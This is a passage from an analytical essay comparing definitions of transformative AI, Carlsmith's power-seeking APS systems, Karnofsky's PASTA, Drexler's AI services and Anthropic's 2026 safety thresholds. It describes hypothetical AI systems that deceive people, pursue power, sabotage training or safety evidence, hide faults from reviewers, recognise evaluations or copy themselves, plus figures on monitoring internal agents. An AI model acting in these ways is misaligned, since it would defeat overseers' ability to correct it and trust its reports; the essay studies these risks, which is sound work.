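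A transformation may become inevitable long before it happens. Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most of it was still to come. Open Philanthropy's forecasts concerned the corresponding moment for AI, when developments in the technology more or less lock in the effect. A funder has good reason to care about that moment, since later efforts may come too late, but it is very hard to recognise at the time.

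### Disempowerment as a transformation

Carlsmith sets the term aside on the grounds that transformation is the result and not the cause. Carlsmith supports this in a footnote, arguing that AI progress that disempowered all humans would be a transition at least as significant as the industrial revolution, so it would itself count as transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

A risk argument that began with transformative AI would count part of its conclusion twice, because the term is defined by effects, which can include the harms the argument is meant to predict. An insurer would make the same mistake if it estimated a factory's fire risk by starting from the probability of "an event that transforms the site". That probability already includes some of the fires, and the insurer would learn nothing from it about what starts them. It could instead ask about the wiring and the flammable stock,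 which exist before any fire.

The objection is strongest against Karnofsky's short definition. It is much weaker against his description in terms of jobs and wages, because AI systems could be able to do half the world's paid work while humans remained firmly in control. A risk argument based on transformative AI should therefore use a version of the term that refers to ability, although that version loses the term's original appeal, which was that it measured effects.

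Carlsmith also points out that disempowerment does not require the economy to grow at any particular rate. AI systems could take control during ordinary growth, or even during a collapse. Such a takeover would satisfy Karnofsky's short definition without the economic acceleration in Cotra's.

### Transformation by tools that do not plan

AI could meet Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI in an economy with no APS systems. Such an economy could use separate programs to translate documents, read medical scans, design proteins, route freight and run production lines. Each program would take an input, return an output and stop, and people would decide what to make and how to combine the results. The programs would meet the definition if together they could do work that accounted for more than half of all wages.

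Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" is a well-known model of this kind, in which advanced AI consists of many task-specific services instead of one general agent. *Forecasting Transformative AI* counts such services as transformative if they replace enough human work. History also offers some support. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a radical transformation alone, and suggest that clusters of technologies and other social factors caused them together. AI could supply a whole cluster, since the same methods produce language software, computer vision and robots.

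Carlsmith gives several reasons to take the possibility seriously. Translation, protein classification and predicting human responses don't seem to require agentic planning or strategic awareness, at least at the levels of performance he had seen by 2021. Specialised systems often do a job better than general ones and may have less need for either property. Developers might also avoid building planners because they are dangerous, or because a system with these properties might deserve moral concern. He expects any APS systems to arrive among a wide variety of other AI systems, which may themselves have large effects and help people manage the risk. He also allows that APS systems might not play an important role.

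The example depends on the programs having no shared plan. A collection can act as an agent even when its parts compete, as a company does when its departments fight over the budget. Whether the tool economy contains an APS system therefore depends on how its owners connect the tools. A firm that connected them as in Carlsmith's example of an automated chief executive could create one without changing any individual tool. Firms would be under considerable pressure to do this, for the same reasons of speed and cost that favour planning in AGI. AI could therefore transform the economy without an APS system, but the economy may not stay without one for long.

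Some transformations involve much less automation. Karnofsky mentions a dramatic leap in surveillance, achieved by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data. Convergence Analysis describes a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and maintain an extremely stable regime. If officials make the plans and the software only identifies faces and flags messages, the officials have the strategic awareness and the software does not.

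### A dangerous system that changes nothing yet

An APS system can also exist without being transformative. Suppose a company trains a system like the hacking specialist above and keeps it on isolated machines while staff test it. Carlsmith's first premise, which is only about feasibility, is then true. But employment, output and the balance of power between states have not changed, so no new industrial revolution has occurred.

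Epoch's version does not clearly include the system either. Giving everyone access to an expert hacker might cause great damage and lead to heavy spending on defence without changing how the world produces things.

Releasing an APS system would not close the gap immediately. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that many economists think general-purpose technologies raise productivity noticeably only after a delay, once people have improved them and invented complementary products and ways of working. An APS system could therefore be in commercial use for years while growth remained ordinary. Carlsmith's fourth premise could come true during those years. The $1 trillion of damage it specifies is about 1 percent of what the world produces in a year, a terrible disaster but a far smaller economic change than the industrial revolution. A government that waited for transformation before acting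 could fail to act before such a disaster.

Convergence Analysis argues that the delay might be short, partly because people now adopt new technologies faster than they used to. It also argues that "adoption" is the wrong way to think about powerful AGI agents, since the pace of change would depend on the agents' goals and abilities. For a capable APS system with bad objectives, the period between crossing the threshold and transforming the world could be brief, and a warning would be useful only during that period.

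### How much of the risk depends on agency

Writers on existential risk distinguish at least four classes of threat from transformative AI. Intentional threats come from people who misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. Structural threats come from situations AI creates, such as an arms race. Accidental threats come from complex systems that interact in ways nobody foresaw. Agentic threats come from AI systems whose own goals conflict with those of their operators. Carlsmith's argument concerns only the agentic class. This class arguably contains the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, because an agent can work against attempts to stop it. The other three classes of threat can arise without an APS system.

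How much weight to put on agentic threats depends on whether advanced AI will be agentic by default and whether such agents will seek power by default. If both are true, we should expect building transformative AI to cause a catastrophe, and the obvious policy is not to build it. If advanced AI is mainly tools but any sufficiently capable agent would seek power, one reckless developer could endanger everyone by building one, and it makes sense to use the tools to prepare defences. If agents are normal but rarely seek power, other threats deserve more attention, and people may have to consider what they owe to the agents. If neither agency nor power-seeking is the default, misuse becomes a leading concern.

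Transformative AI exists in three of these futures and could exist in the fourth if developers ignored the advice. A government therefore could not choose a policy just by learning that transformative AI is ten years away. Evidence about planning and strategic awareness would help it much more.

### Whether the definitions are too vague for forecasts

Critics doubt that anyone could tell whether a forecast of transformative AI had come true. By one set of estimates, the world economy almost tripled during the industrial revolution, if that is dated from 1760 to 1840. Between 1940 and 2020 it grew roughly thirtyfold, more than tripling by 1965, so the age of the computer might already qualify as a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. It is also unclear how much of the growth software would have to cause, since it was essential to much recent growth but was only one cause among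 many.

The history in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggests a partial answer. Many scholars regard the industrial revolution as the start of self-sustaining growth that continues today, so the boom after 1940 was part of a process already under way. On this view, AI would have to begin a new phase of history rather than extend the current one. That explains the comparison with the industrial revolution, but it makes forecasts even harder to judge, because someone must decide whether a new phase has begun.

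Cotra's growth rate is more exact, but it excludes cases that worry many people. An economy that grew by only 1 percent a year would still be about four and a half times larger after 150 years, and in that time AI could gradually take over most decisions and lock in the values by which society runs, without any acceleration in growth. Defenders reply that the growth figure is a rough guide, that AI could be transformative without producing it, and that they know of no better way to identify something so important. Critics respond, with good reason, that a 10 percent probability is hard to interpret if nobody can say what would settle the forecast. The vagueness matters much more for slower, more mixed outcomes than for extreme ones, because few people would dispute that an economy doubling every three years had been transformed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* acknowledges the problem and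 addresses it by asking experts about several scenarios separately.

### The case for naming the effect and not the technology

The main argument for the term is that nobody knows what form advanced AI will take. Karnofsky wanted to include AI that exceeds human performance in only a few important domains, because its benefits and risks could be very large and differ from those of superintelligence. The broad definition also affected his forecast, since he saw many possible paths to transformative AI that did not involve reproducing most of what human brains do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add that focusing on human-like machines can lead people to neglect other systems with extreme effects.

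The argument for defining transformative AI by its effects is strong for someone deciding which problems deserve money or research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy could prepare for transformative AI without guessing whether it would come from game-playing agents, language models or something else. The argument is much weaker for a developer that has just trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. The developer needs to know what the model can do and how it chooses its actions, and can't learn this before the release decision from a comparison with the industrial revolution or from a future growth rate.

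## PASTA: systems that automate science and technology

In 2021 Karnofsky turned the scientific part of his definition of transformative AI into a separate threshold. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) as AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, whether as one system or as many working together. Karnofsky wanted to avoid some of the baggage of the debate about AGI, because he thinks something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

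### The human bottleneck

Karnofsky focuses on research because he thinks it limits growth. New ideas can make a society richer, a richer society can support more people, and more people have more ideas. But innovation still depends on human minds, and the human population can grow only so fast. Computers help with research but haven't removed this limit, because they cannot do everything required to have new ideas and to make more and better copies of themselves. PASTA could do both, and its ideas would include ways to build more PASTA systems, which would have further ideas. Its operators could copy it, run the copies at different speeds and delete them when a job was finished. Karnofsky thinks this might lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent, but his argument doesn't depend on one, because systems only as good as humans at making more such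 systems could also cause explosive progress.

The words "essentially all" matter because any work left to people limits how fast research can go. If people do a tenth of the work on a project and machines do the rest instantly, the project still takes a tenth of the time, and any further speedup has to come from the human part. Even a very capable research tool therefore falls short of PASTA as long as progress has to wait for its users.

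PASTA nearly guarantees the first of Carlsmith's three properties, advanced capability. His list of tasks that confer power includes scientific research and engineering, and machines that did all of this work, in many copies and at high speed, would almost certainly outperform the best humans at it. The definition of PASTA doesn't mention agentic planning or strategic awareness, so whether PASTA would meet the APS threshold depends on whether systems that automate science would also have both properties.

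### How training might produce PASTA, and objectives of its own

Karnofsky begins with a deliberately unrealistic account of how such a system might be trained. An AI plays a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", with moves such as downloading papers, taking notes and designing experiments. Human judges rate how much its work is helping, and training adjusts the system towards higher ratings. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, by playing against itself and strengthening the associations that led to wins.

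He expects the real process to be more piecemeal. Developers could train separate AIs to write papers, criticise blueprints or design manufacturing processes, using data from people who already do these jobs. Other AIs could learn to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and their judgments could help train the paper-writing AIs. "Manager" AIs could then divide up the work. Some systems might first acquire general skills, such as learning from textbooks, and then learn a science much as a student does. Companies would build different systems for their own commercial reasons, without anyone having to design the whole, until some set of those systems could do all the research work that used to require a person.

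Karnofsky suggests three ways PASTA could end up with dangerous objectives. It might get into the habit of advancing science at every opportunity, and seek to fill the galaxy with settlements devoted to research. It might emerge from efforts to train systems to make money or gain power, and keep seeking those things. Or it might learn a stand-in for the intended goal. For example, a system that received approval whenever its work gave it control over more electricity might start pursuing electricity directly, and people might not notice the difference until the system was quite powerful. With objectives like these, PASTA might deceive people, hack critical systems or develop weapons.

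Some steps in this account are much better supported than others. Karnofsky argues for the bottleneck at some length, here and in earlier posts. He also gives a reason to think that developers might not understand what they had built. Engineers who look inside AlphaZero find mostly a vast set of numbers and no rule such as "control the center of the board". His sketch of training is less well supported, and he calls it radically oversimplified.

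The step to objectives is weaker still. Karnofsky introduces each of the three possibilities with "perhaps" and supports them mainly by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but left many of them caring more about status or enjoyment. For more on whether an AI would have its own goals, he refers readers to other works, including a draft of Carlsmith's report. His argument simply assumes strategic awareness, since a system could not set out to defeat humans without a good model of them. A risk argument that starts from PASTA therefore needs Carlsmith's account of planning and awareness, or something like it, to get from automated science to power-seeking.

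Karnofsky refers to PASTA in the singular for convenience, but he expects a piecemeal process in which many programs have separate training and separate owners. The post's three stories about objectives fit this process less well than they fit a single system that developers train towards a single goal. In a piecemeal process, the objectives of the whole would depend heavily on the managers and on how people connected the parts.

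### A research pipeline with human aims

Suppose a company connects four models to develop a better battery. The first reads the scientific literature, the second proposes materials, the third designs experiments for a robotic laboratory and analyses the results, and the fourth reviews the findings for errors and novelty. The company's staff choose the aims. A single battery project is too narrow to be PASTA, so suppose also that similar pipelines operate in every field of research, including the design and manufacture of computers.

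Whether these pipelines amount to PASTA depends on what choosing the aims involves. If the staff only ask for a cheaper battery, and the research then proceeds at full speed without them, they are customers rather than researchers. If they must also decide which questions are worth asking and when to abandon a line of work, they are still doing research, and progress has to wait for their decisions.

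Carlsmith allows a planner to be a composite system, so none of the four models has to plan by itself. The pipeline as a whole makes and executes plans based on a model of the world if it uses the review of each experiment to choose the next one, predicts which experiments are most likely to lead to a cheap battery, and runs those. It can qualify even though people supplied the goal, because Carlsmith includes systems that plan only after someone gives them a task.

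| How the company connects the models | Enough for PASTA, if every field does the same? | Agentic planning? | Strategic awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff carry results from one model to the next and pick each experiment | No, because staff limit the pace | No, the staff do the planning | No |
| The pipeline tests every proposal in a fixed order | Yes, if it is fast enough | No | No |
| The pipeline uses its results to choose the next experiments | Yes | Yes | No, its models cover only materials |
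| The pipeline also plans how to obtain funding, laboratory time and official approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it models the results of controlling more of them |

The second row shows that PASTA does not strictly require planning. A sufficiently fast pipeline could test hypotheses and discard the failures without choosing any experiment for its expected result. But experiments use up time and materials, and much of a scientist's skill is knowing which ones to skip, so a pipeline that planned would usually be far cheaper to run.

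Strategic awareness is easier to avoid, since a pipeline can choose experiments well without a model of who controls the laboratory. The third and fourth rows differ only in what the company asks the pipeline to manage, so crossing the APS threshold might require an administrative decision but no scientific advance. Carlsmith includes managing scientific experiments among the long-term tasks that people will probably want to automate.

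### Drexler's case for research without agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case for separating the automation of research from agency. He begins with AI research, which consists of many tasks, such as interpreting what users want, suggesting designs, testing systems and upgrading them. Software can take over these tasks one at a time. Each improvement makes the next easier, so progress could become very fast without any program rewriting itself. Stable systems would build other stable systems, which people could test before release.

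Drexler expects comprehensive AI services to develop this way. One service would be to develop new services, so the collection could grow until it covered almost any task. Its products would include agents, but progress would not depend on them. Karnofsky accepts a collection of systems as PASTA, so services that covered all of research would qualify.

Drexler uses translation as an example of a task that can draw on great knowledge without requiring strategy. A translation system might benefit from a deep understanding of psychology, history and engineering, but each job takes in one text and returns another. Training the system for quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on the translation, and scheming about the future would be wasted computation. Drexler applies the same reasoning to systems that develop translation software, because that is a bounded task too.

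Drexler also questions whether competition would force people to hand over strategic decisions. On a battlefield or in a market, a few seconds can decide the outcome, so leaders have reason to automate tactics. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes, and people can evaluate an AI system's advice before acting on it. In research, he thinks basic work on algorithms and training methods could proceed quickly with little human guidance. Developing applications needs more guidance, but he sees this as part of finding out what users want, not as an obstacle.

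Carlsmith's main reply is that many of Drexler's arguments concern the value of agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals. The APS threshold requires neither. Even if Drexler is right that such agents offer little extra value, APS systems could still be common as planners with limited tasks. Drexler himself expects people to want AI that plans and acts in the world, and he says the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study.

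Drexler's point about bounded tasks gives less reason to doubt that automated research systems would plan than to doubt a later step in the risk argument, that they would seek power. A system that plans may have no use for extra power if its deadline is short.

### When people supply the planning

Some critics of Carlsmith's approach argue that an existential catastrophe requires planning and awareness, but that people could supply them instead of the AI system. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at hacking, manipulation and weapons research but has no aims. The system would do the technical work, while officers would decide whom to attack, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. The critics cite the precedent of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The worm had no plans of its own, and the people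 behind it spent years on intelligence and coordination. Because this kind of catastrophe requires only advanced capability from the AI, the critics think it could become possible well before APS systems exist.

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other harms, like that of the faulty electrical grid, are easier to contain. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. This contrast is convincing for a research pipeline that mistakenly recommends a toxic additive, but not for the intelligence agency, whose officers can resist containment by concealing the programme, protecting its computers and retaliating, even though their software is passive.

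Automated science could also produce things that spread by themselves. A pathogen from an automated laboratory would multiply without having any plans, which could make it much harder to contain than Carlsmith's contrast suggests. He acknowledges in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than radiation is, though they lack the intelligence to outwit the people trying to stop them.

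Carlsmith counts agents made up largely of people, such as nations and corporations, as human, but adds that they are not necessarily harmless. His argument leaves misuse aside, so the critics have identified a danger it doesn't cover more than a mistake in it. Misuse and loss of control also call for different defences. People who direct AI systems have to communicate with one another, which investigators can detect. Governments can deter or arrest them, and each person can supervise only a limited number of systems. An AI system that planned for itself would escape most of these limits. A government worried about misuse therefore has good reason to prefer a threshold like PASTA, which depends on what the technology can do for its owners, but PASTA is less informative about the loss of control that concerns Carlsmith.

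The critics' claim about timing depends on advanced capability arriving well before planning and awareness. Two results from 2026 are conflicting evidence on this.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

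The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites Scientific American's reporting that nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, used a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing. Karnofsky's definition sensibly allows for both one system and many, since OpenAI has used both within weeks.

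Mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of this work. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that, a day after the release, OpenAI revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error, leaving 719. About 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Such a check is strong evidence that the reasoning is valid, but it doesn't show that a theorem is new or important.

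It is also hard to calculate a success rate from the release, because OpenAI published only the manuscripts it judged significant enough, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The ratio of 372 families to 4,000 problems therefore reflects the company's selection as well as the model's ability. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power used to produce such results. OpenAI estimated the computing power but did not publish the prompts or name the model. The group has not endorsed the findings.

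If a large share of the proofs hold up, the model has solved many separate problems that experts had failed to solve. It would then be a good example of what critics of Carlsmith's approach have in mind, which is very high ability in a field where success does not seem to require any understanding of power. But mathematics is unusually favourable for automation because it needs no laboratory and a computer can often check the answer. The model was also given the problems, so the results provide little evidence about whether it could choose worthwhile questions.

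People may remain a bottleneck even here. The advisory group called the release the start of a process because humans still need time to understand the work and fit it into existing knowledge, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). If new mathematics depends on people doing this first, the model is not PASTA even within mathematics. It would come much closer if it could build on its own results before anyone understood them.

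### Two rejected papers on machine learning

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research with no ready-made problem and no automatic check. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when data in tables has changed since a model was trained. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for graphics processors and full web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference submissions.

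Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6, but the agents did better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Nine of the eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

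The agents failed mainly at deciding what to do. Their hypotheses were much like the human authors', but they rejected the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their own reviews kept recommending rejection. Those reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed to redesign the research.

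Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. It is also unclear how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. Agents have already beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as improving the training of a small language model, and developers report growing use of AI in their own research. If a lot of progress comes from raising such scores, agents could speed up AI research considerably before they can write a good paper.

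Here the agents could plan before they had advanced capability, the reverse of the order the critics expect. They set schedules, gave work to subordinate agents, monitored their spending and changed course after experiments failed. They did this badly and fell far short of PASTA, but it is still agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. They also offer little support for Drexler's picture of specialised services, since a single general model read the literature, proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and reviewed the results.

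If poor judgement about which line of research to pursue is holding these agents back, developers who want to automate research will have to make them better planners, so in practice PASTA would probably arrive with agentic planning. But Kirgis and his co-authors disagree about whether the failures reflect a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to stick with early conclusions. They intend to repeat the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

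## Anthropic's thresholds for automated research and misaligned systems

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, took effect on 8 July and contains two thresholds relevant to Carlsmith's argument. One covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the other covers AI that automates research and development, which resembles PASTA on a smaller scale. Anthropic has planned safeguards for each, so deciding that it has crossed a threshold has practical consequences.

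### Misaligned systems and access

The first threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raised the odds of a later global catastrophe. The threshold depends on whether the systems could do this if a malicious employee or an accidental flaw in training directed them towards it, not on whether they are already inclined to.

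Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that work inside AI companies, because these systems could interfere with how developers train and deploy later models, or with the evidence developers use to judge whether those models are safe. The threshold may later apply to systems in government.

Anthropic already relies heavily on AI agents and gives them extensive access. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Monitoring software checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Since the agents made more than a billion decisions that month, the software must have blocked more than 21,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards and passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.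 We can't infer from these figures how many agents, if any, were attempting sabotage, but we can get an idea of how much activity needs monitoring.

Agentic planning is the one of Carlsmith's three properties that this threshold comes closest to requiring, since goal-directed operation is much the same thing. But the threshold requires far less ability than Carlsmith's definition of an APS system. An APS system must outperform the best humans at something that confers power, whereas a mediocre coding agent could meet Anthropic's threshold if it had permission to change the code that trains the next model.

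The threshold doesn't require strategic awareness. Subterfuge takes some knowledge of what overseers look for, but that is closer to situational awareness. An agent could hide a fault from the people who review its code without understanding what would follow from controlling a government. If a person directs the sabotage, that person can supply the understanding of power that the agent lacks.

Carlsmith's definition does not include Anthropic's conditions about reliance and access. The hacking specialist described earlier, which its developers keep on isolated machines, is an APS system, but it does not meet Anthropic's threshold because nobody relies on it and it has no access to anything sensitive. The mediocre coding agent meets Anthropic's threshold but is not an APS system, so neither threshold implies the other. Carlsmith leaves deployment to his fourth premise, and a threshold that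 already includes access would change what he has to establish in his later premises.

A system can cross this threshold without being very dangerous, if it has no harmful objectives or if safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar argument. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers. Only the first claim is about ability. The claims about misalignment concern what the models are disposed to do, which Carlsmith takes up in his third premise. Anthropic acknowledges that the models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that they might recognise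 evaluations more often than it has detected. Either error would weaken several of the claims.

### Two ways to automate AI research

The second threshold concerns AI that fully automates, or dramatically accelerates, the work of large teams of top researchers. It applies to fields where rapid progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it thinks this field suits the strengths of current systems and is easier to assess. It also thinks faster progress in AI could quickly lead to the dangers in the other fields.

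There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
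- The rate is also twice the fastest that Anthropic has seen without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, developers in an ordinary year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so a developer that doubles its rate of progress achieves an 81-fold increase in one year. An 18-fold increase would fall well short.

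Automation would have to speed up research even more if computing power kept growing at its old pace. Computing power would then contribute a factor of three, and better algorithms would have to contribute the remaining factor of 27, or 3 × 3 × 3. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one year, so research on algorithms would have to go three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress.

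Anthropic distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. The threshold in OpenAI's framework is higher, at a fivefold speed-up.

The July 2026 version also specifies that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose that new ideas became so hard to find that progress would have fallen to half its usual rate, but AI tools kept it at the usual rate. AI would have doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but an outside observer would see no acceleration. Anthropic excluded this case because the same forces might continue to offset each other. The threshold is supposed to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement,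 in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more. Anthropic admits that turning this idea into a workable test has proved difficult.

The replacement test is close to PASTA, but it covers only AI research at one company and adds a limit on cost. As with PASTA, systems that passed it would very probably have advanced capability and would probably plan, although the definition doesn't require planning.

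The acceleration test is further from Carlsmith's threshold because it measures the pace of progress and doesn't describe any particular system. Many separate tools could together produce the doubling while people chose every experiment. Programs that only make an expert faster don't count as having advanced capability, so a company could meet the acceleration test even if none of its systems had that capability.

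| | Misaligned systems | Replacement of research staff | Doubled rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Not required; moderate ability is enough | Very probable | Not required; tools that assist people could be enough |
| Agentic planning | Required, as goal-directed operation | Not required, but likely in practice | Not required |
| Strategic awareness | Not required | Not required | Not required |
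| Access to sensitive assets | Required | Not required | Not required |

Judging by its recommended safeguards, Anthropic thinks that systems at the threshold for automated research could be deceptive agents, although a system doesn't have to be one to meet the definition. It recommends that, at this threshold, every leading developer make a strong argument that training has not given its models dangerous goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It also recommends that developers be able to show that malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause one. Anthropic recommends very high standards of proof because AI systems might by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

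### From replication to research

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. This threshold was in one respect closer to Carlsmith's concerns than either current threshold, because a system that acquires computers and holds on to them gains a kind of power. Doing so for long would be hard without planning.

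In October 2024 Anthropic reduced the replication threshold to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, did not call for its next tier of safeguards. The same revision introduced a threshold for AI that significantly advances AI development. Anthropic worried that such systems could bring rapid, unpredictable advances that outpaced its ability to evaluate them. In March 2025 it split this threshold into a lower one for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and an upper one for AI that could dramatically accelerate effective scaling.

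Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, so changes to how they work matter well beyond one company.

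Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. This delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such an argument, it will also delay if necessary to match their safety. The policy defines "highly capable" by the threshold for automated AI research, so that threshold still affects when Anthropic would delay.

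The rewritten policy has mixed effects on how much we should trust Anthropic's judgement about its own thresholds. A company that must pause when it crosses a threshold has a strong reason to conclude that it hasn't. The new policy weakens that reason, so Anthropic is more likely to admit crossing a threshold, though the admission would also have less effect.

The February version described AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress, and called the change minor. Its staff's experience later showed that productivity gains and progress can differ greatly.

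### How Claude came to meet the research threshold

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for entry-level research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

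In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the first Risk Report under the new policy did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its models were being used, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and granularity of its questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

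Anthropic now has a more detailed measure, the R&D Automation Index. It grades AI's role in each kind of research from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's measured AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area.

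Yet *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the August Risk Report put the acceleration of progress at less than a factor of two. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At the start of November, Anthropic still had not designated any of its models as exceeding the threshold.

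These figures are consistent because the share of research that AI leads is not the same as the rate of progress. Suppose 26 percent of the work used to take 26 percent of the time, and Claude now does it instantly. The other 74 percent still takes as long as before, so the research as a whole goes only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). To double the speed, Anthropic would also have to complete the remaining work about one and a half times as fast. Its researchers might manage that with AI as a collaborator, but they would still have to wait for experiments and computing power. Claude may also have taken over the easiest tasks first.

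The index is Anthropic's measurement of its own work. The company acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI produced. The same caution applies to its estimates of acceleration, so an outside investigation by METR in the autumn was valuable.

### METR's investigation and the November filing

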